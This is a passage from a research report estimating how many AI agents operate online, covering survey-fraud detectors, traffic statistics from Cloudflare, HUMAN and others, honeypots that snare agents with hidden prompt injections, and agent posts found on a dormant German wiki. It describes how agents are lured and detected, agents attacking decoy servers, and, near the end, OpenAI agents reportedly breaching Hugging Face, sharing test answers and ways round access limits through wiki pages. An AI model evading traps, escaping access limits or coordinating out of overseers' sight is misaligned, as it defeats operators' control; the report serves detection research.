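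Language models have since removed some of the clues that such tools relied on. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. They found the group partly because some accounts had posted the model's refusals, which mentioned that it was an AI language model. Programs designed to recognise machine-written text could not reliably separate these accounts from human ones, although the accounts' interactions with each other still revealed them. A more careful group would not have posted the refusals, so the count of 1,140 leaves such groups out.

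### AI agents in online surveys

Online surveys are the closest thing to a field trial of agent detectors, because companies pay people to answer them and agents could collect the money. Two studies reached very different results. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed their tests for AI, depending on the platform. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They flagged 1% or fewer on every platform except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they flagged 11% to 16%.

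Chen and colleagues also gave their tests to people in person, and 2.4% of them failed. If that is the false-alarm rate and the tests caught every agent, the correction lowers the 6% estimate to 3.7% and the 41% estimate to about 40%. But people answering at home for a small payment are probably less careful than people with a researcher in the room. If 5% of people at home failed, the lowest estimate would drop to about 1% and the highest to 38%. The result for the best platform therefore depends almost entirely on how attentive its human users are, and careless answers are common. Researchers quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* consider careless people a bigger problem than bots.

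According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon and colleagues' main check caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and flagged none of 124 completed by people. That result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.4%, so the platforms where the check flagged 1% or less of respondents might have had no agents. False alarms at that rate can't explain Mechanical Turk's higher figure, but the flagged respondents there gave inconsistent answers and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers had three AI chatbots take the same survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues concluded that the flagged respondents were mostly old-fashioned scripted bots, which would mean that their detector correctly detected automation but mistook scripted bots for agents.

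The survey company Prolific built the detector, paid for the study and employs two of the study's authors. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI could complete surveys undetected, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool. The figures may soon be out of date. Rilla and colleagues showed that agents that are free to use can complete surveys on a home computer with a powerful graphics card for little more than the cost of electricity, which weakens the argument that agents are rare because surveys pay too little.

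One way to measure false alarms under real conditions is to run a detector on data from before AI tools were widely used. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) applied its detectors to surveys from before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and found a much higher share of AI-written answers in the later ones. Almost any flag on the older surveys must be a mistake, so the rate of flags on them estimates the false-alarm rate among ordinary respondents. A website with detailed logs from before AI agents existed could use the same method, but the estimate would apply to current traffic only if human visitors have not changed since, which is doubtful given new browsers and devices.

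A more direct approach is to check records of what people did instead of using detectors. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them to the times of 712,930 survey submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1.00% of the submissions, whereas earlier estimates from self-reports and detectors ranged from 0% to 35%. The study covers people who consulted a chatbot, not agents working alone, and it would have missed help from other companies' models. Sehgal and colleagues still needed a classifier to decide whether a chat had helped with a survey, but a submission with no chat at the same time could not be wrongly counted as AI-assisted.

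The choice of unit mattered as much here as it did for requests and instances. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of submissions, but 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. An error-free detector that flagged workers instead of submissions could have produced a figure almost 70 times as high from the same behaviour.

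## Agents in web traffic statistics

The most widely quoted figures about AI agents come from companies that carry or inspect traffic for other people's websites. Cloudflare and Akamai run content delivery networks, whose servers stand between websites and their visitors, use stored copies of pages to answer many requests, and block attacks. Bot-detection companies such as HUMAN Security and DataDome check visits to their customers' sites for signs of automation. All of them see far more traffic than a researcher with a test website. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that Cloudflare averages over 81 million requests a second. But the companies mostly publish shares and growth rates of requests, which readers often mistake for numbers of agents.

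### How the companies sort traffic

The companies work from the same kinds of clues as the laboratory detectors in the previous section, such as IP addresses, user-agent strings and behaviour. These clues are imprecise, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), because a website doesn't control its visitors' software. From them the companies sort visitors into roughly five groups:

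- People using ordinary browsers.
- Declared crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which collect pages for training or for a search index and give their names.
- User-triggered fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, which retrieves pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question.
- Agents that click, fill in forms and buy things, such as ChatGPT Agent or Perplexity's Comet browser.
- Unknown automation, which includes price scrapers, password-guessing programs and anything else that behaves like a program without saying what it is.

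The boundary between fetchers and agents is blurred. A chatbot that searches, reads a page and decides what to read next works in a loop, as an agent does, but each website records only a fetch.

Each company also defines its categories differently. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) divides AI-driven traffic into training crawlers (67.5% in 2025), "AI scrapers" that fetch current information (31.9%) and agents (the remaining share, about 0.6%). ChatGPT-User alone accounted for 31.8% of AI-driven traffic, so the scraper category probably consists almost entirely of ChatGPT looking things up for its users. The agent share matches the combined share of Comet (0.4%) and ChatGPT Agent (0.2%), and no other agent is among the ten largest sources, so HUMAN's figures on agents in 2025 may describe little more than these two products.

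DataDome uses "AI agent" much more broadly. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests between July and September 2026. Two of Meta's crawlers sent half of these requests. Browsers controlled by agents sent 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of the average monthly total.

### Cloudflare's 57.5%

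On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". His figure for bots' share of traffic came from a live gauge on the company's website, so published versions differ slightly. *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (Hello Partner, 2026) gives 57.2%, and *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives 57.5%.

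Prince credited "agentic traffic" for the change, and some reports went further. Wheatley (2026), in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*, attributed the whole 57.4% he saw on the gauge to "agentic bots". Goodfellow (2026), in a message titled *There are now more bots than humans on the internet*, treated the share of traffic as a count of bots and humans. The gauge supports neither claim, because it counts requests and includes every kind of bot.

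In 2025, the last year for which Cloudflare published a full breakdown, AI companies' bots sent an average of 4.2% of requests for web pages. Google's main crawler, which serves both search and AI training, sent another 4.5%. People sent 43.5% and other bots 47.9%, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. Training crawlers dominated the AI companies' share, and at their peak they sent 32 times as many requests as bots acting on a user's question. The AI share has probably grown since, but it would have had to grow enormously for agents to send most of the bot traffic by June.

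The same breakdown casts doubt on the milestone itself. If people sent 43.5% of page requests in 2025, bots sent more than 56%, almost the same as in June 2026. In the first days of June 2025, the share from non-AI bots alone exceeded the share from people by as much as 25 percentage points. Prince may have been referring to a different data series, and he called the data "a bit messy".

The 57.5% also covers only requests for HTML, the file containing a page's text and structure. A person's browser also downloads images, scripts and fonts, while many bots fetch only the HTML. When Cloudflare counts requests for all kinds of content, people still make most of them. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) puts the bots' share by that measure at 35.5% for the third quarter of 2026. The two shares are compatible if each page a person opens generates about two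 and a half times as many requests as each page a bot fetches.

### A rise of 7,851%

HUMAN Security's best-known figure is that traffic from agents grew by 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. The company notes that this traffic started from "a very low base". At that rate, a website that received one agent request a day in 2024 would have received about 80 a day in 2025, an increase its owner might not notice.

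This added little, according to HUMAN's other figures. The table sets all AI-driven traffic in January 2025 at 100, and its other values are calculated from the published shares and the total growth of 187%.

| | January 2025 | December 2025 | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 90 | 212 | 122 |
| AI scrapers | 10 | 69 | 59 |
| Agents | Close to 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All AI-driven traffic | 100 | 287 | 187 |

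Training crawlers grew the most slowly, by 136%, but added about 25 times as much traffic as agents did. By December agents accounted for 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, so their share of all traffic must have been smaller. But HUMAN's chief executive told MediaPost (*Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*) that about 2% of the online traffic the company observed was agentic. If he meant the 1.7%, he mistook a share of AI-driven traffic for a share of all traffic. If AI-driven traffic were a tenth of all traffic, for example, agents would make up 0.17% of the total.

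DataDome's newer figures show the same fast growth from a small base. Traffic from agent-controlled browsers rose from 12.5 million requests in August 2026 to 58.2 million in September. A third of the September total came from Muse, an agent that Meta made fully available only on 22 September. Comet's traffic fell by 65% between July and September. Because the category has so few products, one launch can multiply the total, so the growth rate in a launch month is a poor guide to growth over the next year.

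### Thales, Akamai and 51Degrees

Thales, which owns the security company Imperva, publishes an annual report on bots. The 13th edition, *2026 Bad Bot Report* (2026), covers 2025. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that 53% of the traffic Thales observed was automated. The figure of 51% that still circulates comes from Imperva's previous edition and describes 2024. Ground News' *AI Bot Traffic Surges 300% in One Year, Akamai Reports* wrongly credits that figure to Akamai and wrongly attributes the traffic to "AI-powered bots". Thales' percentages include all automation, most of which long predates language models.

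Akamai's figures are hard to reconcile. *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) reported that traffic from AI bots had quadrupled in a year and reached nearly 1% of all bot traffic on Akamai's network. Eight months later, Akamai's *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026) put AI bots at 47.9% of all traffic to commerce sites in December 2025. Both figures can be right only if total traffic to commerce sites on the network, including human visitors, was at most about 2% as large as the network's bot traffic. That is implausible even if AI bot traffic had doubled between the two reports.

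*Akamai warns commerce is top target for AI bot attacks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the 47.9% first as AI bots and then as automated traffic in general. The second description would make the figure unremarkable. A third reading seems most likely, that commerce sites received 47.9% of all AI bot requests, although Akamai didn't word the claim that way. This would fit with Akamai's *Publishing Industry Under Attack* (2026), which ranks media second among industries with 13% of AI bot traffic. The figure doesn't measure agents under any of the three readings, since training crawlers triggered more than 70% of Akamai's AI bot detections in commerce.

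51Degrees, a British company that identifies the devices and software visiting websites, counted sessions instead of requests. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than three billion visits in the year to May 2026. AI companies' bots made up 13% of sessions, up from 8% a year earlier. Amazon's bots (4.1%) and Meta's (2.9%) had the largest shares, and both companies use them mainly to collect pages. 51Degrees left out Google's main crawler because nobody outside Google can tell whether a given visit is for search or for AI.

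### Why the figures differ

The companies' figures differ partly because they are shares of different kinds of traffic, so the lowest and highest figures in this table could all be correct. CloudResearch, which recruits people for online surveys, found that agents made up less than 0.1% of its survey traffic, which includes almost no crawlers.

| Company | Share | Of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
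| Cloudflare | 57.5% bots | Requests for web pages | June 2026 |
| Thales | 53% bots | Traffic that it observed | 2025 |
| Cloudflare | 35.5% bots | Requests for all content | July–September 2026 |
| 51Degrees | 13% AI bots | Sessions | Year to May 2026 |
| Cloudflare | 4.2% AI bots | Requests for web pages | 2025 |
| HUMAN Security | 1.7% agents | AI-driven traffic | December 2025 |
| DataDome | About 0.7% agent browsers | AI traffic, including crawlers | September 2026 |
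| CloudResearch | Under 0.1% agents | Survey traffic | – |

The companies that publish these statistics also have different customers. OpenAI's bots sent 69% of the AI-driven traffic in HUMAN's data. In 51Degrees' data, AI bots made up 13% of all sessions and OpenAI's bots 0.09%, less than a hundredth of the AI total. HUMAN counts requests rather than sessions, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. HUMAN also found that more than 95% of AI-driven traffic went to shops, media and travel sites. Such businesses buy protection against bots, so the concentration may reflect who HUMAN's customers are as much as where AI systems go. More than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare's network, but those sites also chose the service, and a site with a bot problem has more reason to choose it than one without.

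Companies disagree even about the total share of traffic that comes from bots. Fastly, another content delivery network, put it at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026). Benjamin cites a separate Fastly estimate of 49%.

### Why a traffic share is not a population

Suppose that 1,000 people each open 50 pages a day and that 10 agents are active. Only the number of requests each agent makes changes between the rows of this table.

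| Requests per agent per day | Agents' share of visitors | Agents' share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 | 1% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 91% |

In general, if A agents make r requests each and H people make q requests each, the agents' share of traffic is

s = A·r / (A·r + H·q)

and the number of agents per person is

A/H = s/(1 − s) × q/r

Estimating A from s therefore requires r, the number of requests per agent. Prince gave a rough idea of r at a conference in March, where he said that a person shopping for something might visit a handful of websites, while an agent might visit 5,000, about a thousand times as many, as Information Age reported. If this ratio held everywhere and agents had sent every bot request in June, there would have been one agent for about every 740 people. Even if agents had sent all of those requests, they would have outnumbered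 people only if each agent made less than about 1.35 times as many requests as a person, and agents are conspicuous because they make many more.

The calculation can also go wrong in the other direction. The price-comparison job at the beginning of this report produced 2,000 requests from 50 instances. A single instance working through the whole list would have produced the same 2,000, so traffic can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

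DataDome recorded 29.1 million requests from Meta's Muse in 12 days, or about 2.4 million a day. If each instance made 40 requests and ran for six minutes, as in the price-comparison example, about 60,000 instances visited DataDome's customers each day, and about 250 were active at any moment. If each made 5,000 requests, fewer than 500 instances visited each day. Meta could determine the actual number from its own records.

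Bots' share of traffic can also rise because human traffic falls, even if bot traffic stays the same. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled kinds of website fell by as much as 40% in less than a year. If people and bots each sent half of a site's traffic and the human half fell by 40%, the bots' share would rise to 62.5%. The effect of low human traffic is extreme in small places. Bots accounted for 92.8% of page requests from Gibraltar, which has fewer than 50,000 inhabitants, and a few busy servers there could easily make more requests than all of them.

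### Agents in the wrong column

All these statistics depend on detectors, whose errors matter most when agents are rare. An agent running in an ordinary browser is easily counted as a person. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) concluded that publishers could not tell such agents from normal human browsing, although laboratory detectors often can.

Other agents are counted as scrapers. TollBit describes services that fetch pages on an agent's behalf. The website then records a visit from the service's crawler, and a single service may work for thousands of agents. Agents can also bypass web pages by using an API, an interface through which programs exchange data directly. Counts of HTML requests don't include this activity. At the brokerage company Alpaca, agents' share of monthly API calls rose from single digits to 30% in one quarter, according to The Next Web's *Dead internet theory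 becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*.

Impostors inflate the traffic figures for well-known AI bots. HUMAN found that a significant portion of the requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from somewhere else. Impostors use these names because many websites let well-known AI bots in. Cryptographic signatures can expose them, but only if the operator they impersonate signs its requests.

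The agent counts are therefore probably too low overall, especially for agents whose operators want to hide them. An agent that had escaped its operator's control would have no reason to identify itself, and would most likely be counted as a person or as unknown automation.

### Who benefits from a large number

Almost every company in this section sells products that become more valuable as bots multiply. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reported in September that more than half of the traffic reaching its customers was automated and that agents were the fastest-growing part. The same post introduced tools for identifying automated visitors and charging them for access. Weiss and colleagues, who work for Cloudflare, wrote that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold", but they were referring to all non-human traffic, and they took some of their data from an investor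 presentation. HUMAN advertises its product for managing agents in the same report that contains the 7,851% figure.

This is a good reason to distrust the headlines, but a weaker reason to distrust the counts. The companies also published figures that undercut their own claims, such as HUMAN's 1.7%, Akamai's "nearly 1%" and Cloudflare's 4.2%. These deserve more confidence than the growth rates, because a company that wanted to exaggerate would have left them out. CloudResearch has an interest in reporting a low figure, since its customers pay for answers from real people, so its low figure needs the same caution as Cloudflare's high one.

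Few others could produce comparable figures, because the data consist of the private logs of thousands of businesses. The companies could make their figures much easier to check without releasing those logs. They could publish the number of agent requests each month along with the total number of requests, using categories that stay the same from year to year. They could also let outside researchers send known agents through their networks and report how many were classified correctly, which would provide the error rates needed to correct the figures.

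## Decoy servers that attract agents

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to attract intruders and record what they do. It looks like an ordinary server with a weak password or an old security flaw, but it does no real work, so nobody has a legitimate reason to log in. A honeypot, like a network telescope, receives almost no ordinary traffic, but it can also test its visitors because it replies to them.

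*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of honeypot. A low-interaction honeypot replies according to simple rules, which makes it cheap and safe to run but easy to recognise. A high-interaction honeypot is much closer to a real application and keeps intruders busy for longer, but it needs real system components that they could misuse.

Most visitors to either kind of honeypot are scripts. To count AI agents, a honeypot needs a test that agents pass but scripts and people fail.

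### Hidden instructions and response times

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, built such a test, with two steps, at Palisade Research. Their honeypot imitates a server that accepts logins over SSH, the service administrators use to type commands on a remote machine.

The first is a prompt injection, which is text meant to make a language model follow instructions from someone other than its user. Reworr and Volkov put such texts in the server's welcome message, in the output of common commands and in some of its files. In one, they ask the model to enter a made-up command, "cat8193", before it continues with its task. In another, they explain that the command needs a key, the name of the first US president. A script that sends a fixed list of commands ignores these instructions, but an agent's model reads the output before it chooses the next command, so it may follow them.

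In tests on the researchers' own agents, a prompt injection worked better when worded as an "important message" than as an order to ignore previous instructions. It worked less well when it included a request for the agent's original instructions, so the honeypot shows that request only after a visitor has entered the made-up command.

A person could also read the text and do what it asks, so the second step measures how quickly the visitor responds. The researchers' agents usually answered within about 1.5 seconds, too fast for a person to read the text and type a reply. Palisade calls a visitor that passes the first step a potential agent, and one that passes both a confirmed agent. Timing alone would not distinguish agents from scripts, since about 96% of all interactions with the honeypot took less than 1.5 seconds.

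### Palisade's results

Reworr and Volkov ran the honeypot on 10 IP addresses in several countries. To attract attackers, they gave it sensitive-sounding domain names, such as one that resembled an Israeli defence site, and had it listed on Shodan and Censys, search engines for exposed machines.

The first report, in October 2024, counted 6 potential agents in 813,202 attempts. By January 2025, the total had reached 8 in 8,130,731. The latest totals, from December 2025, are on the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*.

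| Date | Attempts | Potential agents | Per million attempts | 95% interval per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.7 to 16 |
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.42 to 1.9 |
| February 2025 | 10,832,565 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.5 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 0.84 | 0.46 to 1.4 |

Only 3 of the 14 also passed the timing test. One session passed with an average response time of 1.6 seconds. In another, the visitor obeyed the hidden text but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, which suggests a person or a slow agent.

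Unlike the website detectors described earlier, the honeypot produces very few false alarms. Even if all 14 detections were mistakes, the false alarm rate would be about one in a million attempts. Its sensitivity is unknown, because nobody can tell how many agents read the hidden text and ignored it. Agents have also improved a great deal and gained many more users since the last of these early counts.

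### What eight detections imply

Rare events that happen independently of each other follow the Poisson distribution. If a honeypot detects m agents on average in a period of a given length, the chance that it detects exactly k is

P(k) = m^k · e^(−m) / k!

With a count of 8, the 95% interval for m runs from about 3.5 to 16. If m were 3.5, a count of 8 or more would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if m were 16, a count of 8 or fewer would be about as rare. Dividing both ends by 8.13 million attempts gives the interval in the table.

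The fall from 7.4 to 0.98 per million is too large to be due to chance. After the first report, the honeypot detected 2 more potential agents in 7.3 million attempts. Allowing for chance, that is a rate of at most about 1 per million, compared with at least 2.7 in the first period. The rate can fall without agents becoming rarer if scripts make more attempts, and the number of attempts grew tenfold in about three months.

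The intervals are also too narrow because the detections were not independent. According to Palisade Research's dashboard from February 2025, the 8 detections came from four addresses, and two neighbouring addresses produced 6 of them. If one operator used both, the 8 detections came from only three operators, and the interval for a count of 3 is about 0.6 to 9. The 14 detections in the December total came from seven addresses.

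A count of zero also contains information. The chance of detecting nothing is e^(−m), which falls to 5% when m is 3. After a count of zero, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the honeypot would detect fewer than 3 agents on average in a period of that length. To turn this into a limit on the population, one needs c, the chance that a given agent visits the honeypot during the period, and s, the chance that the honeypot recognises it. The population N then satisfies

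N < 3 / (c × s)

The table applies this to a honeypot with 10 addresses that detects no agents for a month, assuming that the honeypot recognises half of its agent visitors and that the internet has 20 million similar servers.

| What each agent does in the month | Chance of a visit | Largest population consistent with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Probes random addresses, 10 a second | 6% | About 100 |
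| Attacks 1,000 of the 20 million servers | 0.05% | About 12,000 |
| Attacks 10 of them | 0.0005% | About 1.2 million |
| Never attacks such servers | 0 | No limit |

The *AI 2027* variation forecast 100,000 rogue instances. A month without detections would rule out a population that large if each instance attacked a thousand servers, but would be almost no evidence against it if each attacked ten.

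### Why attempts are not attackers

The number of attempts Palisade recorded is a poor guide to the number of attackers because a few sources made so many of them. A single address made 156,368 attempts, about 11,000 times as many as all 14 potential agents together. A script that guesses passwords may try thousands, while an agent that gets in on its first guess adds only one attempt. The agents' share of attackers could therefore be far higher than their share of attempts.

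Counting visitors by the software names they report would be even less accurate. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes one operator who visited a small group of honeypots over six days, running a single script from six rented machines and stealing 53 sets of fake login details. On each run, the script used between 43 and 473 different user-agent strings, many of them copied from AI companies' crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Someone counting the strings would have recorded hundreds of visitors, including many AI bots. The fake login details gave better evidence because they triggered an alert when used. The operator tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft.

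A decoy's design also affects how many requests it receives. Vero and colleagues had AI agents attack two kinds of imitation web application. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests when a language model wrote the decoy's replies and 30.7 when simple rules produced them. A honeypot operator who switched from rules to a language model could therefore record more than twice as many requests from the same number of attackers.

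### Agents on newer honeypots

Newer honeypots rely more on behaviour to identify agents. One used Beelzebub, an open-source honeypot framework, to imitate a website with fake passwords and prompt injections hidden in its pages. According to daily.dev, within hours it recorded a suspected agent that made 58 requests over 19 minutes. The visitor switched between several programs, took fake passwords from comments in the page's code, worked in bursts, and changed its strategy partway through.

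This behavior looks like an agent's, but the visits came through an exit node of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses by relaying their traffic. Many people share each exit node, so some of the switching between programs could have come from different visitors. Finding the passwords is better evidence of an agent than the switching, although a script that searches pages for words like "password" could also find them.

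Amazon runs a far larger network, MadPot, with tens of thousands of decoy sensors. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a visitor to a sensor that imitated an MCP server, which connects AI models to outside tools. The visitor read the descriptions of the tools and within 348 milliseconds had identified one that supplied login details for cloud services. Within ten seconds it had tried the details and opened a second connection. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error.

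The Russian report *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* (Antipov, 2026) calls the visitor only a probable AI attacker. Speed and a lack of errors are weak evidence, since scripts have both. The visitor's flexibility is more convincing. The Taiwanese report *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) says the visitor tried five ways of moving the test data out, changing methods whenever one failed.

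The visitor averaged about eight seconds per action. At that pace it would probably have failed Palisade's timing test, even if it had obeyed the hidden text. Palisade's count of 3 confirmed agents may therefore leave out real agents that think for longer or run slower commands.

Amazon's largest figure counts attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software, which rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) makes clear that these were attacks on AI systems. People, scripts or agents could have carried them out, so the figure is not a count of agents.

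Some decoys offer visitors a language model, which lets researchers learn much more about them. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that several attackers ran their own AI work through decoy model servers to avoid paying for it. One group had used up its paid credits and was running a workflow with five active sub-agents. A decoy model server receives the text that each agent instance sends to its model, which can help researchers tell the instances apart. This only works for agents that need to borrow a model.

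### Do AI attackers fall for decoys?

A honeypot can count only the agents that fall for it, and in laboratory tests most do. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques for misleading, exposing or trapping AI attackers, such as fake login details designed to tempt a language model or tasks that trap it in a loop. Most of the techniques do not use prompt injection. They protected all 11 practice machines used in the tests. In experiments by Vero and colleagues, attacking agents could report a honeypot and leave, but their detection rate for decoys that used a language model was well below 40% in most cases.

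The broadest comparison with people comes from the security company Horizon3.ai. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) showed 21 language models 174 pieces of text that an attacker might find when exploring a system, such as file lists and web server replies. The models marked what they would attack and chose the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers in an earlier study.

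When a model called something a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked the target 73% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Models that recognised more traps were no better at avoiding them.

The models probably chose more traps than people did partly because they were more willing to attack anything. They also marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, against 44% for the human testers. Choosing a trap in a questionnaire carries no risk, while an attacker on a live server risks exposure. The study is therefore better evidence that models are drawn to bait than that an agent told to stay hidden would take it.

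*Say Shibboleth* cites an experiment in which an AI attacker correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed clues to look for, compared with 19% without the clues. An operator who gives an agent such clues could also have it skip any server it suspects is a honeypot.

The same paper tested hidden text like Palisade's on five current models. In 30 runs, the agents sent 27 messages to the address given in the text, but they never gave the true name of their model, which the text had asked for. The messages are still useful for a count, because an ordinary script would not have sent any. But every agent recognised the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could analyse for suspicion, the agent also called the server a trap. The agents kept attacking and warned their operators, who could pass the warning on to other agents.

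The paper's own traps make disclosing this information part of the agent's task. A decoy server might require each visitor to name its model before handing over any passwords, as if this were a normal login step. In the same comparison, agents gave the true name in 14 of 15 runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, but their writing style still revealed the right model in 77%. Other traps identify the harness, for example by delaying a reply and recording when the agent gives up.

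A small trial on the open internet caught real agents, including one that combined a model and a harness the researchers had not tested. They plan a larger network to track which models and harnesses attackers use over time. It could show one model becoming more common among attackers, but it could not easily count instances, because copies of the same agent would give the same answers.

A more intrusive method runs the defender's code on the attacker's machine. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven honeypots that the security firm NebuSec built for ARTEX, an open-source attack agent that criminals also use. In laboratory tests, six of them got NebuSec's code to run inside the agent's container, its isolated working environment, in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh did so in all 8. Code that runs there could in principle help show whether two visits came from the same machine, which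 an address or writing style cannot do. According to *Say Shibboleth*, this approach can amount to hacking back, so defenders may be unable to use it widely.

### Which agents visit a honeypot

A honeypot samples agents that look for weak servers. Palisade's honeypot could attract agents that scan for SSH logins or choose targets from Shodan or Censys, and Amazon's decoy tool server attracted an agent that knew how to use MCP. Agents that compare prices, write code or attack a specific company would have no reason to visit either server, and neither would the agents on the German wiki.

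A honeypot's count may combine criminals' agents, agents that no operator can stop, and security researchers' own agents, particularly when the honeypot is as well known as Palisade's. Using many kinds of decoy would cover more of the agent population, but each kind would still attract only agents that have a use for what it offers.

### Honeypots for rogue agents

Some people concerned about rogue agents propose exploiting this selectivity with decoys that offer things a rogue agent would want badly and that businesses and ordinary people would hardly need. One example would be a fake data centre that rents out computers without asking who the customer is. The decoys would range from obvious traps for crude agents to well-hidden ones that only a capable agent could find, and a public gauge would combine the results. If only the obvious traps recorded visits, rogue agents would probably still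 be at an early stage. Visits to the hidden ones would be a more serious warning.

Supporters want to build the decoys soon, while there are few rogue agents, to measure the normal level of visits from curious people and criminals, who might also want to rent computers anonymously. A sudden rise above that level a week after a company released a new open model would suggest that people or agents were using the model in dangerous ways.

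Critics object that publishing such plans defeats them, because the discussion may end up in the training data of the models that the traps are meant to catch. One critic suggested that people who build honeypots should announce that they exist but share the details only in private. The proposer replied that publicity would encourage more people to build honeypots, and that early rogue agents that knew about them would waste resources on excessive caution. But if that caution keeps agents away, visits will fall even when the number of agents does not, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the danger has passed.

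A second objection is that a highly capable AI would recognise every trap, or would have better ways of getting what it needs. The author largely accepts this and aims the decoys at early agents, which might be capable enough to survive without an operator but not to recognise a good decoy. Keeping the details secret from these agents matters more than keeping the plan secret. An agent that knows some data centres are fake still has to get its computing power somewhere, and it can avoid the fake ones only if it knows which they are.

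## Traces agents left on public websites

In September 2026, researchers found agents by searching records that ordinary websites had already published, such as a wiki's edit history and a link-checking service's reports. A honeypot operator, by contrast, has to wait for agents to turn up. OpenAI's agents had been using other people's websites in unauthorised ways for months before the public heard about it. Most of the messages they left on the wiki have survived, but researchers can't tell from the messages alone how many agents wrote them.

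### A message board on a dormant wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers, reported the first find on 4 September. They had started looking for agents after the news that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They tried several methods, and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes their account of one that worked. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website a program with read-only permission might still be able to write on. Its answers included early wikis, and it named particular wiki programs in response to a follow-up question.

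The researchers found about 18,000 posts by agents. Most were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the rest were on similar sites. Moderators had deleted many of the pages, but DseWiki stores every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could reconstruct almost everything.

The posts show that each agent had to look up statistics online and answer a series of questions, usually five. It had plenty of time for the first question, then a break, then very little time for each of the others. Agents that had already seen the later questions could post the answers for other agents, and many did. They also shared ways around the limits on their internet access.

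| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents try to edit a public test wiki |
| 24 May | They first succeed in posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | Posting jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 21 June | Addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | The agents abruptly stop |
| 26 June | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit |
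| 1–2 July | The agents post for the last time, on a different topic |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms that the agents were its own |

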